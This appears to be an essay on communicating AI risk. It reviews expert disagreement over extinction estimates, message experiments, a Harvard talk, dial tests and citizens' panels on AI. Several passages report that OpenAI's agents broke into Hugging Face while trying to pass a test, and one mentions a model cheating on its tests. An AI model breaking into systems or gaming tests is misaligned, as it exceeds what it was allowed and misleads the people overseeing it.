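It isn't obvious which group a lay listener should believe. Specialists know the technology better, but people who expect a catastrophe may be more likely to go into the field. Superforecasters have a better record, but it comes from questions that resolve within a few years. Forecasts of AI progress can also be badly wrong. Kestin and Soares point out that AI matched winners of the International Mathematical Olympiad over a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted.

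Naming the camps makes the disagreement clear. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about that risk. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Reporting only the midpoint, about 10%, would misrepresent both groups.

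However, camps can look further apart than they are. According to the full report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), neither group moved much towards the other. But the concerned group put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. A listener who heard only "20% versus 0.12%" would not know that the sceptics mostly doubted the danger would arrive this century, rather than dismissing it altogether.

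Superforecasters aren't always the less worried group. In the 2026 panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a smaller harm, AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster put the chance at 70%, the median expert at 62% and the median member of the public at 35%. The labels "sceptic" and "worrier" are therefore useful only when the kind of harm is specified.

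An average of experts' probability estimates leaves out experts who decline to give one. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050, and defined what it meant by catastrophe. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University put the risk at 60–80%, others considered it low, and a third group said that too little was known to make an estimate.

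Explaining why experts disagree takes the most time, but it is the only one of these presentations that helps people understand the disagreement. A legislator who learns that experts disagree about whether people would notice trouble early enough can ask what would make early detection more likely. If she learns only that the estimates range from 1% to 25%, all she can do is pick one or choose a number in between.

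### Whether to give a number at all

Critics argue that these numbers look like measurements but aren't. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable. A 10% forecast of extinction fails that test in practice, because survival wouldn't disprove it and nobody would be left to check it after an extinction.

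The numbers are also very sensitive to the probability given to each step of an argument. Suppose an argument for extinction has five steps, all of which must hold. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier steps hold, ends up at 33%, while someone who gives each 60% ends up at 8%. Barrett and colleagues met the same difficulty when they tried to calculate confidence in a small part of an argument that an AI system was safe. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, they had to be 99.3% sure of each of its seven components, and they doubted that anyone could be that sure of judgements about the future.

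Defenders of numbers reply that people who leave them out are still guessing. A legislator who votes against an expensive safety rule has acted as if the risk were acceptably small, even if she never put a figure on it. A number at least lets other people see that judgement and argue with it, whereas "meaningful risk" can mean almost anything. Even Barrett and colleagues, who found confidence hard to quantify, thought that trying to do so could improve the underlying argument. Forecasters can also make predictions about nearer events. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a one-in-four chance that the smaller harm event would happen by 2031, and checking a series of such forecasts against events would show whether its members deserve to be believed.

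The critics are right about a bare figure from one person, which tells listeners very little and soon loses whatever conditions it had. Their objection is weaker against a survey result, because "half of the researchers who answered said 10% or more" is a claim about researchers that anyone can check. A speaker could put it like this:

In December 2024, AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. About half of those who answered said 10% or more, and about a quarter said 1% or less. Only one in ten of those invited replied. The estimates are judgements, because there are no past cases to count, and they depend on how fast people expect AI to improve and whether they expect governments to step in.

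Another of Hanania's readers argued that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for very similar policies. Measures that place little burden on companies, such as mandatory incident reporting, would be worth having at either probability, so the argument is convincing for them. It is less convincing for a ban on more powerful models, because someone who puts the chance at 0.12% and someone who puts it at 20% could reasonably vote in opposite ways.

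## Experiments comparing messages about AI risk

Campaigners who want people to press for AI rules have to decide which danger to mention first. Expert estimates of likelihood won't settle this, because people may ignore a likely harm and protest against an unlikely one. Researchers have therefore begun to compare messages about different dangers. In two large tests, one American and one British, extinction ranked last, but the top-ranked harm differed.

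### Seismic's test of 18 messages

Trippenbach and colleagues, who think campaigns should start from everyday harms, tested 18 short messages on 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their local representative.

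Each respondent answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Market researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. People who rate messages one at a time often give them all high marks, and MaxDiff avoids this by making them choose.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores of any theme, so their wording seems to have mattered little. The researchers also varied the approach, for example by describing a risk, appealing to a consensus or telling a story, and found that this mattered less than the theme.

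People over 65 responded most strongly to messages about children and jobs, 25- to 34-year-olds to inequality, and Trump voters were among those most interested in weapons. The paper's abstract describes existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it ranked last or second to last for most groups and fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

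With only three messages per theme, one bad message can make a whole theme score poorly. Mental health did poorly mainly because of the message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". The other two mental health messages averaged about zero, meaning people picked them as most and least compelling about equally often. A campaigner who dropped mental health after seeing this result might be abandoning the subject because of one badly worded message.

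The high score for jobs also doesn't necessarily mean that people who picked a message about jobs as the most compelling of four would contact a politician about it. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw losing one to AI as a political matter. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

### How MaxDiff scoring works

A simple way to score a message is to count how often people picked it as most compelling, subtract how often they picked it as least compelling, and divide by how often they saw it. Suppose people answer 1,000 questions, each offering the same four messages. The counts below are invented.

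| Message | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 400 | 150 | +25% |
| Children | 300 | 150 | +15% |
| Weapons | 200 | 250 | −5% |
| Extinction | 100 | 450 | −35% |

The scores must add up to zero because every question produces one "most" and one "least", so some messages will have negative scores however good the whole set is. A score of −35% does not mean that the message put anyone off.

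To measure a message's effect, researchers have to compare people who read it with people who read nothing. Suppose that 10% of people sign a petition after reading nothing, 16% after reading about extinction and 18% after reading about jobs. If most people picked the jobs message whenever they saw the two together, the extinction message would finish last in a MaxDiff test, even though it had raised signatures by more than half. The test would also produce a winner if none of the messages raised signatures at all.

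Scores also depend on what else is on the list. If the researchers replaced the weapons message with a warning that AI will make pop songs duller, many people would pick that as least compelling, and the extinction message's score would rise even though its wording stayed the same. Trippenbach and colleagues' result therefore supports only the claim that, among these 18 messages, Americans in October 2025 tended to find the ones about existential risk less compelling than the ones about jobs and children.

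### Social Change Lab's British trial

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, published a trial better suited to measuring a message's effect. The trial randomised 3,467 British adults, and the researchers preregistered it by recording their plan before collecting data. Participants read about an AI harm and then answered questions about their willingness to act.

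A forum post by a technology founder, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, gives the results as scores on an index. Environmental harm scored highest with 100, job losses scored 58, harm to relationships scored 38, and human extinction scored lowest with 14. Over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end.

These figures are second-hand and come from the same post as the doubtful claim about falling concern over loss of control, so they need checking against Social Change Lab's own report. The post doesn't explain how the index works. A top score of exactly 100 suggests the results were rescaled, so 14 shouldn't be read as 14% of people being willing to act. It also doesn't give the number of signatures for each harm, which would be the best evidence of which harms moved people to act.

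Social Change Lab asked for money on Manifund, a website where donors back research projects, to test messages on about 1,600 people divided among eight conditions. If the larger British trial also had eight conditions, each group had about 430 people. With a quarter of them signing the petition, two groups would have to differ by about six percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. A trial of that size could distinguish a strong message from a weak one but could not reliably rank eight messages.

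According to the forum post, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act when a harm was happening now and when it affected others, especially those they felt responsible for. The reading material was assigned at random but participants' anger was not, so the finding about anger is only a correlation. People who already distrusted technology companies may have been both angrier and more willing to sign.

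Social Change Lab had expected anger to matter. Its article for Waging Nonviolence (2025), written before the trial, listed grievances first among five ingredients of a successful movement and described anger as the most obvious one. The researchers recorded their plan in advance, which makes it less likely that they went looking for a result they already believed in. However, evidence from other petitions is less encouraging. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* describes a study of 24,785 petitions in which outrage helped them spread but didn't bring them more signatures. Koenig and McLaughlin (2018), in *Change is an emotional state of mind*, showed people a petition modelled on those at Change.org. A negative tone made readers angrier and more anxious, but the results did not fit the common view that anger makes people more likely to act.

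An online experiment by Brodeur, at the University of Ottawa, provides some independent support for the strong result for environmental harm. Negative messages about AI's environmental effects increased support for regulation and reduced support for subsidising AI, and it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them. The experiment did not compare these messages with ones about extinction.

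### Whether extinction stories crowd out other concerns

Some critics also object that talking about extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming. An editorial in *Nature* made this complaint in 2023, soon after hundreds of researchers and executives signed the statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. If the critics are right, an extinction message that works could still do harm.

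*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about immediate harms. People were already much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

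The result is fairly strong evidence that individuals do not have a fixed amount of worry to divide among risks. It is weaker evidence about institutions, where topics compete more directly for limited time. A council committee with two hours for a hearing cannot spend ninety minutes on extinction and ninety on biased hiring software, however concerned its members are about both. The experiments also measured concern after people had seen a few headlines, and years of news coverage could have a different effect.

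Hoes and Gilardi's result also matters for the Seismic ranking, because it shows that a theme can rank last in a comparison and still change people's minds. A much smaller test seems to support this. Wilson reports in *Effective AI Outreach* that after about three minutes with educational material, 79% of 100 participants said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. But the pilot relied on participants' own reports of how they had changed, and Wilson wants a mass movement for AI safety. Participants may have guessed the answer he hoped for.

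None of this shows that the change lasts. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment on AI and automation, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared after two months, and there is no obvious reason to expect the effects of a headline about extinction to last longer.

### Why the rankings differ

Jobs came top in the American test but scored little more than half as much as the environment in the British one. The simplest explanation is that the American test, by Trippenbach and colleagues, had no messages about the environment. Other lists have had the same gap. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking asked about 16 concerns, including weaponised drones, superintelligence and the suffering of AI itself, but left out AI's energy and water use and the effects of data centres on nearby communities.

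The studies also asked people to do different things.

| Study | What people did | Jobs | Extinction or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic survey, five countries, June 2025 | Said whether a risk concerned them | 57% concerned | About 60% concerned |
| Seismic MaxDiff test, United States, October 2025 | Picked the most and least compelling messages | Highest of six themes | Lowest of six themes |
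| Social Change Lab trial, Britain, March 2026 | Said how willing they were to act | 58 on the index | 14 on the index, the lowest |

About as many people in the survey were concerned about loss of control as about job losses, because they didn't have to choose between the two. The MaxDiff test made people choose, which can turn a mild preference shared by many people into a wide gap in scores. Willingness to act depends instead on whether people can see anything useful to do.

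Without being inconsistent, a person could worry most about one AI risk, choose a message about another, and take action on a third. For example, a warehouse worker with a teenage daughter might worry most about losing his job to a machine. Shown four messages, he might pick the one about chatbots and children because it provokes the strongest immediate reaction in him. The only petition he signs all year might be against a data centre at the end of his road, because he thinks the council might listen.

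Results differ again when people have to name the dangers themselves. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked people in the United Kingdom for the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next century, without offering a list. It estimated that 9% of British adults would mention AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction and 37% for pandemics. The AI figure shows only what comes to mind unprompted, and it may be out of date after two years of near-constant news coverage of AI.

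News can affect the other rankings too. According to the forum post, Social Change Lab saw anger about child safety surge in participants' written answers during the peak week of the scandal over Grok, a chatbot that people had used to make fake nude images. Trippenbach and colleagues note that they ran their test just before the release of *A House of Dynamite*, a film about a nuclear attack. Both tests also took place before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Speakers warning about losing control of AI can now describe that event instead of asking people to imagine one.

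### Three psychological explanations

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction messages fail because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They admit that applying these psychological ideas to AI is "inferential", since nobody has tested them on AI directly. Some of the ideas have also held up better than others in other research.

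The argument about death draws on Terror Management Theory, according to which reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and their existing worldview. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that listeners will dismiss a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". They even suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with it.

The evidence for this theory is weaker than they imply. In a classic 1994 experiment, Americans wrote about either their own death or watching television, then judged the writers of two essays, one praising the United States and one criticising it. Those who had written about death favoured the patriotic writer more strongly. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment at 17 laboratories, with 1,550 people remaining after exclusions, and did not reproduce the effect, even where laboratories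 had followed advice from the original researchers.

Supporters of the theory disputed an early version of these results. Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski (2020), in *A Word of Caution About Many Labs 4*, objected that Klein's team had included laboratories with fewer participants than its own plan required. When they removed those laboratories, they found the effect among the ones that had followed the original researchers' advice. Haaf and colleagues (2020) then reanalysed the data under many assumptions, including different rules about which laboratories to count. Most of their analyses gave evidence against the effect, and they estimated its size as small, between 0.03 and 0.18 standard deviations.

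Many Labs 4 tested whether thinking about death makes people more patriotic, not whether they avoid the subject. They might still avoid it, and many people never make a will. But Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned, which suggests that they do not dismiss warnings of mass death out of hand. Estimates of the risk also rose at the Harvard talk, though its audience had chosen to attend. Health campaigns have warned smokers for decades that smoking could kill them, and fear-based messages generally worked in the meta-analysis that Zhou and colleagues cite.

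The evidence for the second explanation, exponential growth bias, is much better. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling, and even educated people who have heard of this mistake still make it. AISI's estimates of AI's cyber skills show how it could affect judgements about AI. If a model can handle tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, and that length doubles every 4.7 months, the length will reach about 94 minutes after a year. Someone who expects the same increase in minutes in the second year will predict just under three hours, whereas continued doubling would give more than nine hours.

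Speakers can reduce this bias. *Correcting Misperceptions of Exponential Coronavirus Growth Increases Support for Social Distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) found that Americans tended to imagine the virus spreading at a steady rate. Participants who were warned about this mistake made better estimates and became more supportive of social distancing. This is a reason to explain doubling with a worked example, and speakers can do so while still mentioning extinction. A listener may also have a good reason to doubt the forecast, since nobody knows how long AI's abilities will keep doubling.

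The third explanation, lack of personal reference, rests on the self-reference effect, in which people remember words better after considering whether the words describe them. Symons and Johnson (1997) pooled many such experiments in *The Self-Reference Effect in Memory* and found that the effect was reliable. However, the effect is on memory, and people can remember a message without caring about it.

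*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Mann and Falk, 2025) compared 17 ways of encouraging 7,624 people to act. Those that emphasised the subject's relevance to people's social lives worked best at getting them to share news articles. Climate change, like AI, can seem distant, so this result gives some support for tying a danger to things people already care about. But sharing an article takes very little effort, so the result may not apply to more demanding actions.

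Trippenbach and colleagues anticipate a counterexample, the 1983 American television film *The Day After*, which drew huge attention to nuclear war even though that also threatened people with extinction. They reply that nuclear war was not abstract in 1983, because schoolchildren had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions of people remembered the bombing of the Second World War. That is a fair point, but the film also helped make the threat concrete by showing the bombs falling on ordinary families in Kansas and Missouri, and a good storyteller might do the same for AI.

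The forum post gives a different third reason, that a story needs someone to rescue and extinction leaves nobody, and wrongly attributes it to the same paper. There is a little evidence on this point. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports that the most compelling of several AI stories had an identifiable victim, poisoned by a nerve agent that an AI had designed. That story was also the only invented one, and the others came from real news reports. So a catastrophic danger need not be less compelling than a present one if the speaker describes what happens to a particular person. But describing individual victims is not a dependable way to move people. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated a well-known experiment in which people donated more after reading about one named child than after reading statistics, and found no such effect.

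### Whether to open with extinction

The results stand even if all three explanations are wrong. Extinction came last in both tests, so campaigners who want signatures this month have some reason to open with something else. Opening with extinction would lose one reader who replied to the forum post. That reader thought the arguments for extinction risk were mistaken and refused to join any movement devoted only to it, but would join one concerned with harms that are already visible.

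People who favour discussing present harms first also cite what people do outside experiments. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly when the statement on extinction appeared in May 2023 but stayed very low overall. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. The forum post compares the roughly 300 people who attended an extinction protest in London in February 2026 with the 1,800 who signed a petition that stopped a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town.

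The second comparison is not a fair test of messages. Signing a petition takes far less time than joining a march. The Pennsylvanians may also have taken part because they could win. They were asking a local body to reject one building, which it had the power to do, whereas nobody in London could have granted the marchers' demand.

Nate Soares, the speaker at the Harvard event, is the best-known advocate of the opposite approach. In *A Case for Courage, When Speaking of AI Danger* (2025), he urges people who think AI could kill everyone to say so plainly. In his experience, listeners take the danger more seriously when the speaker isn't embarrassed by it. An audience can reasonably infer that someone who leaves a warning until late in a text doesn't quite believe it. Soares is describing his own experience, not an experiment, and both message tests used written text, so they couldn't show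 whether confidence in a speaker's voice makes a difference.

Honesty matters as well as effectiveness. Suppose a campaigner thinks job losses are a minor problem and extinction is likely, but talks only about jobs because that message scored well in experiments. Her listeners will misunderstand why she wants regulation. If they find out, they may doubt everything else she has told them. A campaigner who worries about both can start with either, as long as she also discusses the other.

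People may also back remedies for the problem they have heard about, and these may do nothing about the problem the speaker has in mind. Someone worried about jobs may reasonably want retraining or a tax on automation. A parent may want age limits for chatbots, and someone living near a data centre may want it built somewhere else. None of these measures would have stopped OpenAI's agents from getting into Hugging Face.

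Trippenbach and colleagues accept this risk. They warn that campaigns could stall at age restrictions or "symbolic bans", but hope that public anger about present harms will lead to more broadly useful rules, such as safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. An audit of how a chatbot treats teenagers might also reveal that the model cheats on its tests, but only if the law requires auditors to check for this. The forum post points out that California regulated companion chatbots in the same 2025 session in which it passed a law on catastrophic risks from the most powerful models. That doesn't show that concern about chatbots helped the catastrophic-risk law to pass, and the post's author calls the link the least proven part of his argument.

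Leicht is more pessimistic in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*. He expects any mass movement to need very simple claims and existing grievances, such as fear of unemployment or dislike of technology companies, and he thinks careful policy proposals would be lost as a result. Trippenbach and colleagues agree that a movement narrowly about AI safety would be a mistake, but they think a broader one can be steered, so the disagreement is about who would control the movement once a few million people had joined.

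Opening with extinction doesn't guarantee that listeners will support the right remedy either. Listeners who conclude that AI is immensely powerful may want their own country to build it first, and the reader who disliked extinction campaigns thought they helped AI companies advertise. Whichever danger she opens with, a speaker can make the wrong conclusion less likely by naming the rule she wants and explaining how it would prevent that danger. For example, "Companies should have to report it when an AI system breaks into someone else's computers" is harder to mistake for a demand about jobs than "we need to regulate AI".

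An experiment could compare the two openings directly by randomly assigning people to read a message that starts with jobs, a message that starts with extinction, or an unrelated text. Both AI messages would end by asking for the same rule, and all participants could then sign a real petition for it. A month later, the researchers would ask them which rules they supported and what those rules were for. The researchers would need about 1,800 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in signatures from 10% to 13%, so even this simple experiment would have to be larger than either the Seismic test or the British trial.

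## Public talks, focus groups and citizens' panels

Message experiments usually give people a few sentences or a page to read. At a public talk, in a focus group or on a citizens' panel, people can spend an hour or several days hearing an argument and asking questions. These formats suit dangers that take several steps to explain, such as goal misalignment. But they are expensive to repeat, and organisers often survey only the participants, so it is hard to tell what changed their minds.

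### An hour at Harvard

The Harvard event in March 2026 was mostly discussion. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and audience members asked questions for another 13. Kestin had collected objections beforehand from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. One was that large language models may be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI, because they learn from human writing and so might be better at interpreting what people want.

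Kestin and Soares, who were evaluating their own event, call the conversation two-sided. This is partly fair, but a moderator can raise an objection and move on, whereas a sincere opponent will keep pressing it after hearing the answer.

The mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, much less than the 20-point jump in the median. People had picked one of seven bands, such as 40–60%, and the researchers used its midpoint as the person's estimate, so the median could only stay the same or move by a whole band. Of the 89 people, 54 picked the same band both times. The number who changed bands depended on how much people said they had already heard about the subject.

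| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Ten self-described experts are too few to show that the argument works only on people who don't know enough to see through it. Only two of them moved, both downward, which would happen a quarter of the time if each were equally likely to go either way. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to engage with the objections. Another possible explanation is that the experts had already heard most of the arguments, which would also explain why people who had read a great deal moved so little.

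The evidence about newcomers is stronger, but Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just heard several surprising arguments may have decided that she had known only "a little" beforehand, so the talk may have affected who counted as a newcomer.

The audience was self-selected, so the figures are limited evidence about other people. Before Soares spoke, the audience's mean estimate was about three times the mean in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, though the question was also worded differently. Almost everyone already agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, so the talk could mainly strengthen existing agreement. The share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. Anonymous answers should have reduced the pressure to please the speaker, but probably did not eliminate it.

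The share of people who felt very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28%. Those who raised their estimates tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign of greater clarity. That may be right for some, but an hour with a fluent speaker can make people feel they understand something when they don't. A newcomer who learned how far experts disagree could reasonably have become less sure.

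A short comprehension test would have helped to separate these possibilities. The researchers could have asked people to explain why training on human writing might make a model safer, and how Soares responded to that idea. People who could explain both would have followed the argument, whatever number they gave for the risk.

The organisers of a future talk could also get a comparison group without turning anyone away, by choosing half the audience at random to answer the questions before the talk and having the other half answer afterwards. Both halves would have chosen to come, and nobody would answer twice. One audience of 180 would probably be too small to detect a difference of six points, so the organisers would have to do this at several talks. Social pressure would still be a problem, because only the people answering afterwards would have just listened to the speaker.

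### Dial tests before and after Hugging Face

Campaigners can use a dial test to find out which sentence loses an audience. People turn a dial, or move a slider on a screen, to show how they feel as they listen to a script. Researchers can see the average rating dip at a particular phrase and then ask the group why. Engagious' *We solve messaging challenges* describes both steps. Engagious has run its dial tests online since 2020, which lets people from different parts of the country join the same group.

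Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of tests with conservative and liberal men and women in the United States, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026. The firm recommends an argument that starts with present problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy. The argument then moves to an emerging problem, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, before turning to future problems, in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, or AI threatens people by itself.

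The argument ends with proposed remedies. The US Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks. Companies would report worrying incidents and would need a "kill switch" for a crisis. The government would tighten export controls on AI chips, states could pass safety laws if Congress did not, and citizens would get more say over data centres.

In July, the script cited the worries of three heads of AI companies, Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced this with an account of the incident at Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says people no longer dismissed the future problems as scaremongering.

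The incident plausibly explains the difference, but the script had changed in other ways too. Engagious had replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't think applied to them, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. The new script also admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction. Either change could have made people more receptive to what came next. Testing both accounts of the danger in the same week, with the rest of the script unchanged, would have shown how much the incident contributed.

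The size of the effect is also unclear, because Engagious gives no participant numbers or dial scores. It doesn't name a client either. It calls one script "pro-safety" and the other "techno-optimistic", and reports that the second contained many weak arguments. Participants doubted its promises about health, food and the economy, and did not accept that AI would be an endlessly patient tutor for children. This may mean that the case for optimism is unpopular, or that the optimistic script was poorly written.

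The tests also don't show whether campaigners should open with present harms. Engagious expected that order to work before testing began, and it reports no group that heard the same points in a different order.

A vivid example can also persuade people of more than it proves. Engagious describes the incident as science fiction becoming reality, but the break-in alone doesn't show that AI threatens humanity. A moderator could have asked participants what the incident did and didn't show, to find out whether they had understood the argument or had only been frightened by the story.

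Even so, participants gave reasons that a poll would probably have missed. Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy and preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Some conservative men worried that American rules would do nothing to restrain China, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals expected companies to flout the rules or the government to enforce them badly. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Someone drafting a bill could learn more from these objections than from another poll of how many people favour regulation.

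### Science fiction as a reference point

After hearing about the Hugging Face incident, Engagious' participants mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Maximum Overdrive*, *Mission: Impossible*, *I, Robot*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious thinks the script may have prompted these references by mentioning Hollywood. Participants had familiar stories to compare the incident with, but those stories don't all suggest the same idea of what went wrong.

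In *Maximum Overdrive*, machines start killing people as the Earth passes through a comet's tail, so no engineer is to blame. In *Terminator*, a military computer network turns on humanity, which fits the common picture of AI as an enemy. The 2004 film *I, Robot* comes closer to showing goal misalignment. Its central computer has not been hacked and doesn't hate anyone, but it concludes from its instructions to protect people that it must take control of them for their own good.

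A speaker could therefore use a film rather than apologise for it, for example by asking "What does *Terminator* get wrong?" to find out whether listeners still think an AI has to hate people to harm them. *I, Robot* would need a different correction, because its computer reasons about the good of humanity, while OpenAI's agents were only trying to pass a test.

Researchers in Brussels used fiction differently, inventing the technology themselves. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* describes a jury of Brussels residents who considered an imaginary AI system for sharing out electricity during a shortage. The researchers used speculative fiction and AI-generated pictures to help the discussion. Before anyone has built such a system, and without having to decide whether machines are good or evil, people can think about whose power should be cut first and who should be able to overrule it.

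### How people get onto a citizens' panel

The Brussels jury is what political scientists call a *mini-public*. Other kinds include citizens' assemblies, citizens' panels and deliberative polls. According to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), organisers usually invite a random sample of the population and hold a lottery among those who accept. Members then learn about the subject and discuss what to do. The paper cites research in which mini-publics overcame polarisation and were hard for elites to manipulate through framing.

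An assembly's members aren't always chosen by lottery. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a one-day "stakeholder assembly" of 99 people in spring 2026. Stakeholders can offer useful knowledge, but they aren't a sample of the public.

Most people invited to join a citizens' panel ignore the invitation, even when they are chosen by lottery. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland whose organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people. Of these, 734 filled in a questionnaire and 177 offered to attend for four days. The volunteers were more likely to have degrees than the other respondents. The organisers partly corrected for this when they drew the final 40, but they couldn't correct for traits they hadn't measured, such as curiosity about technology.

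Missions Publiques' *A citizens' view of artificial intelligence within the EU* (2024) reports a similar response in Belgium, where 16,200 invitations brought in 1,170 volunteers for 60 places. The organisers paid each member 320 euros, provided childcare, and sent half the invitations to people who were less well off. These measures bring in people who would not go to a book talk. The invitation also named only a subject, whereas people at Harvard knew from the title what the speaker would argue.

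### Who briefs the panel

The Belgian panel met over three weekends in early 2024. Missions Publiques and its partners opened with demonstrations of 15 uses of AI and asked members what they thought. They chose this over an expert presentation, which would have framed the whole discussion. Speakers from universities, business and government then responded to the points members had raised. The organisers left out how AI works because they wanted members to contribute social and human expertise.

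The plan was thoughtful, but the 15 demonstrations of AI at work also gave panel members a framework for thinking about AI. The list of speakers and experts consulted includes two people from Microsoft, and a third sat on the committee that oversaw the panel. Even if none of them gave misleading answers, a member who had never heard how training can reward the wrong behaviour would have had trouble asking about it.

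The panel's views changed a lot on some questions. On a five-point scale, average agreement with "I trust artificial intelligence" rose from 2.6 to 3.8, and agreement that AI's development was worrying fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. That is close to complete disagreement on a question that still divides economists, so it's hard to call the panel's later view better calibrated than its earlier one. Missions Publiques treats the results as confirmation that citizens' panels transform people's attitudes, but it reports no comparison group and no test of knowledge.

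In Switzerland, the EPFL AI Center organised the assembly, helped pay for it and supplied its main expert. Marcel Salathé of the centre gave the opening presentation, which covered AI's history, how it works, what resources it needs, open models and Swiss projects. He spoke again the next day, along with Olga Baranova of the organisation CH++. Two members of the Swiss parliament also took part. A separate association, Demoscan, designed the discussions. In the exit survey, members gave the EPFL team 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality, and on average they reported a more favourable view of AI than before.

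The members also proposed lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as one possible recipient. This alone doesn't show that the briefing influenced them, because in the survey before the assembly, 57% of respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, while 10% trusted technology companies. The briefing may have had more influence on what members left out. In the same survey, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. In their opening message, the members asked for limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself, but none of their final proposals dealt specifically with losing control of it.

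Despite their more favourable view of AI, the Swiss members still wanted it regulated, with a federal AI office, an independent audit body and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. An Irish jury of 24 people took a similar position on AI in health care in late 2024. According to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025), its members called AI "a defining opportunity for Ireland" and demanded strong legislation. Measuring persuasion by how worried people are could miss this, because people may want rules for a technology they expect to use.

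Outsiders can check a briefing before participants see it. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents online with the help of Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and six companies, including Meta and Microsoft. The lab's *People Shaping AI* lists academics and non-profit groups that vetted the material for balance and accuracy. Some of them also answered participants' questions. Participants preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks, but were open to medical or financial ones if, for example, the agent needed approval before completing an action.

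Vetting does not change which questions the organisers ask, though. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) gives its guiding questions as how people should use AI agents and where they see the most value in them. Both questions assume that companies will release agents. Participants could attach conditions, but the organisers did not ask them whether companies should wait.

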